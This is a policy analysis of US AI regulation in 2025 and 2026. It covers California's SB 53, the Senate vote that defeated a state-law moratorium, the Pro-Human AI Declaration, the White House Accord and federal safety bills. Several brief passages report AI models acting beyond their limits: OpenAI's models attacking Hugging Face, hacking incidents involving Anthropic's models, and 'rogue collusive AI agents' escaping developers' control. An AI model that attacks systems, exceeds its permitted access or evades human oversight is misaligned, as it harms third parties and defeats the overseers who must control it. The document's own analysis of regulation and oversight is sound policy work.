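The quality of disclosure matters more when a law relies on it heavily. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that companies should publish test results from both before and after they add safeguards. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still be dangerous if someone can remove its safeguards, and results from only one version can hide this. The paper's review found that Meta had reported its weapons tests of one model in a single vague sentence. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments and their results, but does not specify which version to test or how much detail to give. SB 1047 did not explicitly require both sets of results either,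 but it would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

SB 53 improves on SB 1047 in how it treats models that companies use only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. The summaries could give officials a warning before a model is released, which is when people who fear loss of control most want one. But neither state's law lets officials block a model on the grounds that it is too dangerous, so they would have to persuade the company to stop or ask legislators for new powers.

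## Alliances across camps: the 2025 vote on state AI laws and what followed

California and New York were free to pass their laws on advanced AI partly because the US Senate had rejected a plan to stop them. In the spring of 2025, Republican leaders in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Bereaved parents, unions, Republican governors, right-wing podcasters and people who fear human extinction opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

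Ten months earlier, two CSET researchers had argued that supporters of AI regulation were losing because they would not work together. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) described a feud between "doomers", who fear catastrophe, and "ethicists", who focus on present harms. Meanwhile, technology companies and their lobbyists were gaining the upper hand in Washington.

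Arnold and Toner thought both sides could support five policies, each for its own reasons:

- more AI expertise in government;
- better methods for measuring what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are;
- independent audits;
- public tracking of incidents, and disclosure by developers;
- clear legal liability for harm.

A public record of incidents, for example, would help both people who want to prevent wrongful arrests and people looking for early signs that models are escaping control. Arnold and Toner expected a united coalition to be a powerful counterweight to the industry. They gave no date or measure of success, so their prediction can be checked only loosely against events.

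### How the moratorium fell

Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed the ten-year version, and the House passed it as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But under the Senate's Byrd Rule, a reconciliation bill cannot include provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore changed the ban so that states would have to pause their AI rules to qualify for additional federal broadband funding, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

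The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this version, but Axios reported that it backfired. Opponents warned that states regulating AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, not just of the $500 million in new money. This gave state officials a financial reason to object even if they had no strong views on AI.

Cruz then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's loudest Republican critic. Their compromise cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted some laws that protected children (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). It also exempted Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of a performer's voice. But states would have kept these laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. According to the IAPP, a professional body for privacy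 specialists, 130 organisations warned in a letter that this phrase could still block the child-safety laws. Cruz would not remove it, and Blackburn abandoned the deal.

On the night of 30 June she and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, proposed to delete the moratorium altogether. The Senate voted after four in the morning. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider bill, voted to keep the moratorium.

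The moratorium was less unpopular among senators than the 99 votes to remove it suggest. Cruz himself voted to remove it, after saying that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, also thought until just hours before the vote that it might survive. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and Democrats were united against the moratorium, so four Republicans were enough to defeat it. Once defeat looked likely, the other Republicans had little reason to cast an unpopular vote for the moratorium. The question is therefore why a few Republicans, above all Blackburn, broke with their leaders.

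### Different reasons for the same vote

Opposition to the moratorium extended well beyond the "constellation of conservatives" that an Associated Press analysis credits with eroding support for it, and opponents gave quite different reasons.

| Opponents | Main reason they gave |
|---|---|
| 40 state attorneys general | It would undo reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms |
| 17 Republican governors | States must be able to protect their citizens |
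| Child-safety groups and bereaved parents | Companies could sell chatbots that harm children and face no consequences |
| Unions | The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) joined the child-safety groups in warning about harm to children |
| Conservative media and activists | It was an "AI amnesty" for huge technology companies |
| Senate Democrats | It would override good state laws on consumer protection |
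| AI safety groups | It was a gift to companies that wanted to avoid accountability |

The AI safety groups gave a reason that almost anyone else in the table could have given. Encode, which had co-sponsored California's SB 1047, joined Common Sense Media, the AFT and more than a hundred other groups in a letter to congressional leaders on 27 June. They wrote about deepfake pornography and AI companions that encourage self-harm, but did not mention extinction or loss of control.

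Most of the opponents kept their own frames, so this was not really frame bridging. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas defended states' rights. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, wrote about her 14-year-old son, who she says killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to. They could want the same vote without accepting each other's reasons.

The groups did share some language. "Amnesty", "impunity" and "no accountability" suggest that powerful companies were about to escape the law, which is the AI populists' diagnosis. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, called Republican hostility to large technology companies "the differentiating factor". His view deserves some weight because he was on the losing side and knows the Republican debate well, but he had a reason to blame that hostility rather than a flaw in his own idea. Shared suspicion of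 the companies probably made it easier for the groups to work together, but the alliance depended mostly on their shared opposition to the moratorium.

Cruz's concessions are better evidence of which reasons mattered, because he presumably offered what he thought would win votes. He exempted laws protecting children and performers but not laws about catastrophic risk. Axios likewise reported that Blackburn's main motives were her support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for children's online safety. She also had interests at stake, since Nashville's music industry had championed the ELVIS Act, and in August she announced she was running for governor of Tennessee.

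Blackburn cared less about states' rights as a principle. She said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal ones on children's safety and privacy, which implies that she might accept preemption later. The governors' support probably mattered more as political cover, because a Republican senator could oppose the White House's AI adviser and still side with most of the party's governors.

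Catastrophic risk seems to have played a small part in the public argument. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene came closest to raising it when she wrote that "we have no idea" what AI will be capable of in ten years. Her point is a good argument against a ten-year ban even for someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely. People who worry about catastrophe probably contributed more by organising, as Encode did, than by persuading senators that AI could kill everyone.

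Party discipline might have saved the moratorium if Trump had publicly demanded it. Some of the Republicans who opposed it might then have given way, whatever they thought about children or technology companies. But Trump never publicly took a specific position. Mike Davis, the conservative activist who popularised the word "amnesty", told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral. Cruz said Trump had privately called the compromise "terrific".

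The victory also had a downside for some of the winners, because by protecting state laws on children's safety, Blackburn may have made a federal one less likely. She was the lead Republican sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, and a lobbyist told Axios that her withdrawal from the deal had "frozen whatever momentum was left" for the bill.

### Preemption by other means

Guthrie promised to keep trying, and in November 2025 House Republicans considered adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Many of the earlier opponents objected again within days. NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) announced a letter from attorneys general of both parties, and members of the House, including Matsui (2025), sent another the next day. Congress left the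 measure out of the defence bill.

The administration then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their broadband money, much as Cruz had proposed. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a draft statement that federal regulation already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

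None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) noted at the end of November. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and EPIC says the same of the FTC. No court had yet tested the administration's theory.

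However, lawsuits can push a state to change a law before any judge rules. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law dropped many important requirements for safety and testing. But Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law in August 2025, months before Trump's order, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a retreat that was likely anyway.

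By November 2026, the debate in Congress had shifted somewhat in the states' favour. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the leading House bill on advanced AI, called for "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, so her proposal has better prospects there than another moratorium.

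### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Opponents of the moratorium had only needed to agree that it was bad. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried to get a similarly broad group to agree on shared goals. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how about 90 people, invited by FLI co-founder Max Tegmark, went to a New Orleans hotel without knowing who else would be there. They included church leaders, union officials, supporters of Bernie Sanders and media allies of Trump.

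FLI deliberately invited nobody from AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, an FLI director, told Nguyen that corporate interests always dominated the discussion at other conferences. Hardin (2026) reports in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that the drafting had begun earlier, in a series of workshops. Randi Weingarten, the president of the AFT, helped draft the text but could not attend the meeting that ratified it.

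The result, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), has five themes.

| Theme | Principles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No government bailouts for AI corporations |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Test chatbots before release for effects such as suicidal thoughts |
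| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI |
| Responsibility and accountability | 7 | Criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm |

These add up to 33 principles, though Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34. The first example repeats the demand in the October 2025 statement on superintelligence almost word for word.

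This is much closer to frame bridging than the moratorium campaign was. The drafters connected the signatories' worries through one idea, a "race to replace" people. They say companies want to replace humans as creators, carers and companions, then in most jobs, and finally in making decisions. An actor, a pastor, a union organiser and someone who fears losing control of AI can each find their own concern in that sequence. This seems to meet Gerhards and Rucht's condition for a broad frame, that people can plausibly connect the problems.

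Nguyen reports that even the least popular principle had the approval of 94 percent of those present. That figure is less remarkable because FLI chose the guests and many of the principles leave the hard choices open. Almost anyone can agree that people should share AI's benefits broadly, since the text does not say whether that means higher wages, a tax on AI companies or cheaper products. Signatories also endorse only the "spirit" of the principles. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology policy, signed with a note that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration".

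Supporters could therefore promote the same text in different terms. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies presented it as a defence of the family against a "transhumanist project" by Silicon Valley and the federal government. The campaign group Ekō, on its petition page *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), asks people to sign because, it says, billionaires such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman are treating the world as a laboratory.

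FLI also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters, reported in Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). Eighty percent preferred a description of AI that serves people, with humans in charge and children protected, while 10 percent preferred fast progress without heavy rules. Even among Trump voters, 73 percent chose the first description. But that description combined so many attractive aims that the result shows little about which ones voters would give up for others.

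### Who signed and who lobbied together

Organisations endorsing the declaration include the AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the consumer group Public Citizen. The AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, did not sign, although its separate Tech Institute did. Individual signatories included Steve Bannon, former national security adviser Susan Rice, Megan Garcia, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI.

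The ethicists Arnold and Toner described are less prominent. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and runs the Signal Foundation, signed as an individual, but DAIR, AlgorithmWatch, Data & Society and the AI Now Institute are missing from FLI's list of endorsing organisations. The principles also do not mention racial bias, police surveillance or the working conditions of people who label data for AI. So people who fear catastrophe had mostly found allies among child-safety campaigners, religious conservatives and populists, and had done much less to end the feud with ethicists that worried Arnold and Toner.

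A shared statement costs little, so joint lobbying is a better sign of a real alliance. Weingarten told Nguyen that lawmakers would be more nervous if the AFT joined forces with other unions, religious groups and allies on the other side of politics. Some of the signatories did lobby together six months later. On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders in a letter published by ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. They made three main requests:

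- The government, and not AI companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should have to examine the models.
- Federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed.

Ten of the 20 had endorsed the declaration, either directly or through a sister organisation. They included FLI, Public Citizen, the democracy group Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. But no union or religious body signed the letter, so it did not bring together the whole alliance Weingarten described.

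Seven of the 20, including Encode and the Institute for Family Studies, had also signed the June 2025 letter about the moratorium. They had written about children in that letter, but now told senators that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". This is fairly good evidence that part of the alliance formed over the moratorium had lasted and had adopted the risk-focused frame. It is weaker evidence that the declaration caused this, because the signatories cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and whistleblowers' accounts, and several of them, such as Consumer Reports, had never endorsed the declaration.

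They had also come to support independent audits, one of Arnold and Toner's five policies. But 15 months is too short to show that they have become an advocacy coalition in Sabatier's sense. FLI's Anthony Aguirre and Project Liberty's founder, Frank McCourt, have since co-founded a more permanent body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations and includes policy coordination among its tasks.

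### Why blocking a law is easier than writing one

A few months after the moratorium fell, Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, warned people who worry about catastrophe not to read too much into the victory. He argued that child-safety groups and unions could easily oppose the moratorium because it "preempts everyone's favorite idea". But to support a particular law, each group has to decide whether its own idea is in the bill and what it would give up to keep it there.

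Groups could have opposed the moratorium together without discussing how AI systems should be tested, but a bill in Congress to test them before release might divide those groups. A child-safety group might be satisfied with tests of how chatbots treat teenagers, while MIRI would want to know whether a model could escape human control. A union might see little point in either test if employers could still replace its members, and a conservative who distrusts Washington might oppose the agency that would run the tests.

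According to TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, Tegmark thinks child safety is the best way to win a requirement for testing before release, which could later extend to wider dangers. Leicht doubts that such additions would survive. If a child-protection bill were close to passing and the industry would accept it without a clause on catastrophic risk, he expects the groups with other priorities to let the clause go.

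He instead proposed a trade in which people who fear catastrophe would accept broad preemption of state laws, and accelerationists would accept narrow but strong federal rules for the most capable models. In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft bill that came fairly close to this. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it combined twice-yearly audits of the leading developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected to the draft. A safety group also objected, but because the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). As before, groups opposed the same text for different reasons, even though many of them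 wanted the audits it contained.

The September letter is partial evidence against Leicht's earlier argument that neither alarming incidents nor movement-building would be enough to win policy on the most capable models. Groups with no special interest in those models asked for binding rules on them, although it is still much easier to ask for a law than to keep a particular clause in it.

Congress's rules also make it easier to block legislation than to pass it. Reconciliation let Republicans try to pass the moratorium with a simple majority, but an ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop it. This makes it equally hard to override state laws and to pass binding national safety standards.

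The signatories' request for a federal minimum avoids some of these difficulties. If states can go further than Congress, a union that wants protection from automation and a parents' group that wants limits on chatbots do not have to agree on priorities for a single bill, because each can still seek stronger rules from a state legislature. But AI companies have less reason to accept such a law, since they mainly wanted Congress to end differing state rules.

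## Alarm, money and party: what decided AI policy in 2026

A researcher called Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic eight days before 20 organisations asked the Senate for binding AI safety standards. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Three weeks later President Trump and six AI companies signed a safety agreement. In November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and by early December members had put forward the strictest federal AI bills so far. Coxon's warning alone does not explain these events, because some of the legislation was older than his post and voters had many reasons besides AI to turn against Republicans.

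### Why this warning spread

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. His post accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. By then the post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

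The claim was old, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Seven months earlier a more senior Anthropic employee, head of safeguards Mrinank Sharma, had also resigned with a warning. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) reports that his resignation set off a debate in the technology world. Congress reacted far less strongly than it did in September.

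Benford and Snow's account of credibility helps to explain the difference. Both men were insiders, so trust in the speaker can't explain it alone. But Sharma's letter was poetic and warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", while Coxon named one danger, the companies responsible and a date. Several current Anthropic employees also backed Coxon in public. Since February, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed hacking incidents involving its own models, so anyone who doubted Coxon had to explain those incidents. With only two resignations to compare, nobody can say whether the clearer message or the new evidence mattered more.

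Some members of Congress were already acting on the incidents. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, questioned Anthropic about them on 10 August and wrote again on 2 September to say that the company's answers were insufficient (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Two days after Coxon's post, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week, so they had very likely begun negotiating it before the post.

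Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years". He then pointed to developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" as a sign of what was coming. This suggests that the incidents gave the existential-risk frame evidence it had previously lacked, and that Coxon's post then brought that frame to a mass audience.

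### Congress and the president respond

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, most of them Democrats, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. They agreed on the urgency much more than on the remedy. Besides a ban on superintelligence, they proposed:

- a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, which would revive an idea that California had dropped with SB 1047;
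- a select committee on AI with subpoena power, from Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona;
- federal safety reviews of OpenAI's models, from Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland;
- a duty for companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them, from the Republican Senate leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

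Some legislators found the warning counterproductive. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. That legislator still supported a select committee, partly so that other members' staff wouldn't have to learn about AI.

The House had four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a narrow bill on data centres. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. A frame can persuade many members and still produce no law if it does not persuade the people who schedule floor votes.

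Being in opposition also made it easier for Democrats to voice alarm about AI. They could blame Republicans for inaction without having to pass anything, and many spoke of AI as a task for 2027. This fits Chueri and Törnberg's finding that governing parties talk more about AI's opportunities than opposition parties do.

*Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan and an ally of Trump, said a warning from Dario Amodei had convinced him "we must slow down development". Rogers broke with his party's leader and gave the frame as his reason, which is fairly good evidence that the frame had an effect. But he was running in a swing state when most Americans wanted slower development, so he also had an electoral reason to say it.

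Trump dismissed the warnings and repeated that whoever won the AI race would win overall. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, told OpenAI and Anthropic that they could slow themselves down if they thought development was too fast. Johnson agreed. Their suggestion is a good test of the companies' sincerity but a weak answer to their argument that a firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Sacks and other accelerationists suspected that the leading companies wanted Washington to hold those rivals back.

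### An accord without penalties

Johnson wanted the first step to be a meeting between Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies. On 29 September, Trump hosted the executives at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a deliberately light one-page pact. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members.

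Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks treated the problem as largely dealt with. Both could claim that the accord supported their view because it mentions possible future "laws or regulations".

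The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some after its AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
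| 31 December 2026 | Explain how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

A company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also chooses its auditor and writes its own minimum standards. The organisations that wrote to the Senate in September had already objected to this kind of promise, writing in the letter ARI published that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

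The alarm probably explains why the administration wanted a safety agreement that month, since Trump had shown little interest in one before. It explains the December deadlines less well. By then Republicans had lost Congress, and both the companies and the White House had reason to show that self-regulation worked, before Democrats could write stricter rules. No participant has given that as the reason, so this is a guess based on the timing.

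### Whose diagnosis, whose remedy

Four bills would go further than the accord. Three would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The fourth would ban superintelligence.

| Measure | Closest diagnosis | Main remedy | Progress by early December 2026 |
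|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Accelerationist: regulation would hold back American companies | Voluntary monitoring, audits and board review | Signed; first deadlines at the end of the month |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Incrementalist: government needs better evidence about models | Independent evaluation and power to block models, without binding federal safety standards | Revised bill, not passed |
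| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Risk-focused: advanced AI may threaten humanity | A licence before release, with independent evaluation | Bill announced, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Risk-focused: AI could improve itself faster than people can oversee it | Government evaluators, binding standards, liability and limits on pace | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Risk-focused and populist | Permanent ban, a pause on advanced AI and a new department | Bill unveiled, not passed |

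The diagnoses in the table are judgements, and most sponsors combine several. Schiff warns of an existential threat but also says that Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves, an argument that populists make too. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles to deal with "catastrophic risks and other AI harms" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). That phrase can cover the concerns of both present-harms critics and people who fear extinction.

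The FRONTIER Act has changed the most since Lori Trahan's June draft with Republican Jay Obernolte. Her revised version leaves stronger state laws in force instead of freezing them, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Of the three bills that would set up a regulator, the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The idea predates the current alarm, since Altman, Hawley and Blumenthal all called for licences in 2023. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect put the Trump administration's present approach into law. Companies can withdraw from the present arrangement because it is voluntary, but they could not opt out of a legal requirement.

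Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy drafted the SAFE AI Act and published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. That covers the stage at which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. CAISI, the federal testing centre, could order a company to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set limits and to maintain "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

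Sanders and Casar's bill is the only one that takes the risk-focused diagnosis as far as a ban. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence, create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and make violators subject to up to 20 years in prison. The proposal brought together some unlikely allies. That month, Sanders joined Steve Bannon in urging the government to slow the AI race, which Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, considered perhaps the strangest sight of the week.

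Alarm about catastrophe led to incrementalist tools in the accord, which consists of monitoring, audits and internal standards, all familiar from other industries. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE bills also include those tools. The most important difference is who decides what happens after a model fails a test. The accord leaves that decision to the company, whereas the three bills would let the government stop the release before anyone was hurt. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard, licences and limits on pace go well beyond ordinary regulation.

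California's move from strict rules to disclosure has not yet been repeated in Washington. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed a duty of care and banned risky releases, and a year later signed SB 53, a separate bill that relied on disclosure. The federal proposals grew stricter between June and December 2026. But their sponsors have not yet needed a majority or a president's signature, and supporters of the California legislation gave up their strongest provisions only after the veto. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

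### What the money bought

AI policy also became a campaign issue with dedicated funding. In her guide to AI's political factions, Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused political groups, using Federal Election Commission filings that Transformer's campaign finance tracker had collected by 6 November. The accelerationist side spent $27.9 million of this, and safety groups and populists spent the other $44.4 million, or about 61 percent. These totals are provisional because the groups' final reports were not due until December.

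The AI industry also supplied much of its critics' money, so it was not simply outspending them. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which favors weaker regulation, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in a network that wants binding rules for advanced AI. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* had reported a donation half that size earlier in the year.

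Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists, where it backed Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Filings show $3.2 million in support of Graham, though press reports put it at $4.8 million. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) counts only the South Carolina race as competitive. By either count, the network did poorly in competitive races, but it won in safe seats and finished with more than $20 million unspent.

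The Public First network deliberately supported both parties, so its results help separate the effect of a candidate's position on AI from the effect of party. The table covers only the general-election candidates Gage names, so it leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats. Alliance for a Better Future is a pro-AI group that backed Republicans.

| Who supported them | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
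|---|---|---|
| Public First network | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Alliance for a Better Future | none named | 0 of 3 |

Party predicts these results much better than AI policy does. Predicting a win for every Democrat and a loss for every Republican gives the right result in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Predicting a win for candidates backed by safety money and a loss for those backed by accelerationist money gives the right result in 11.

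One Florida race is an especially clear example because the two networks backed opposing candidates. Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First. In Michigan, Rogers also lost, despite his call to slow down and about $1 million of support from Alliance for a Better Future.

Party also explains most of the populists' record, which looks better than anyone else's. Two groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, spent money against candidates and claimed 11 defeats out of 11. Both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 defeats involved ten people. Nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democrat in Los Angeles, so a swing towards the Democrats cannot explain his defeat. His race would be worth studying for evidence that AI industry money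 had become a liability, though one result cannot settle the question.

Money may still affect policy without winning elections, because legislators who fear a multimillion-dollar campaign against them might avoid the subject of AI. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear Leading the Future less after its defeats, which would be an effect of the election even if AI did not decide the races.

### Did voters care about AI?

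Voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Gage. Almost 20 were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Earlier counts were lower. Hashim reported more than 30 successful measures the morning after the election, and Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reported at least 38 jurisdictions.

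These votes are better evidence about AI than the races for Congress, because people voted on a question rather than a candidate with a party label. A 40 to 1 record is also hard to explain by the national swing alone. But campaigners usually force a vote where opposition is already strong, so the towns that voted are not representative of American towns in general. The results are also weak evidence of which frame persuaded people, because a resident can oppose a data centre over its effect on the water supply without distrusting OpenAI or expecting it to cause human extinction.

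Candidates in larger races tried to use that anger. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate halt to new data centres and unseated Governor Greg Abbott. All three won, but all three were Democrats, so we cannot tell how they would have done without the issue.

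Observers disagreed about how much AI mattered in the election overall. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed Democratic gains partly to voters' anxiety about AI. Hashim judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Newsroom America summary of a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton lists high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption ahead of AI.

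Hashim's judgement and the exit poll can both be right. Someone who had already decided to vote Democratic because of prices could honestly say AI was also a major factor, even though it would not have changed the result. The size of the victory also points to national causes, since an issue that decided only a few local contests would not produce such a large swing. Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including their first in Kansas since 1932, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

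### What the election changed

Preemption offers a rough way to separate the effect of the alarm from the effect of party. In mid-September, when the alarm was at its height, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, none of the three bills that would create a regulator overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

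The power to block models had therefore been proposed before the election, while the protection for state laws became standard only afterwards. Probably the alarm made strong safety powers respectable in both parties, and Democrats then no longer had to offer Republicans preemption in return. The comparison is imperfect because different people wrote the bills. A draft that needs Republican votes in 2027 could easily bring preemption back.

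Those votes will still matter. When Hashim wrote, Democrats looked likely to hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need. If Trump vetoed a bill, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators to reach the 67 votes for an override. They would also need around 29 House Republicans, even if Democrats won the 261 seats that Hashim thought possible. Hashim expects a strong bill to pass in the first months of 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it. In September, Basu had thought federal agreement almost unimaginable until early 2029, whoever won Congress.

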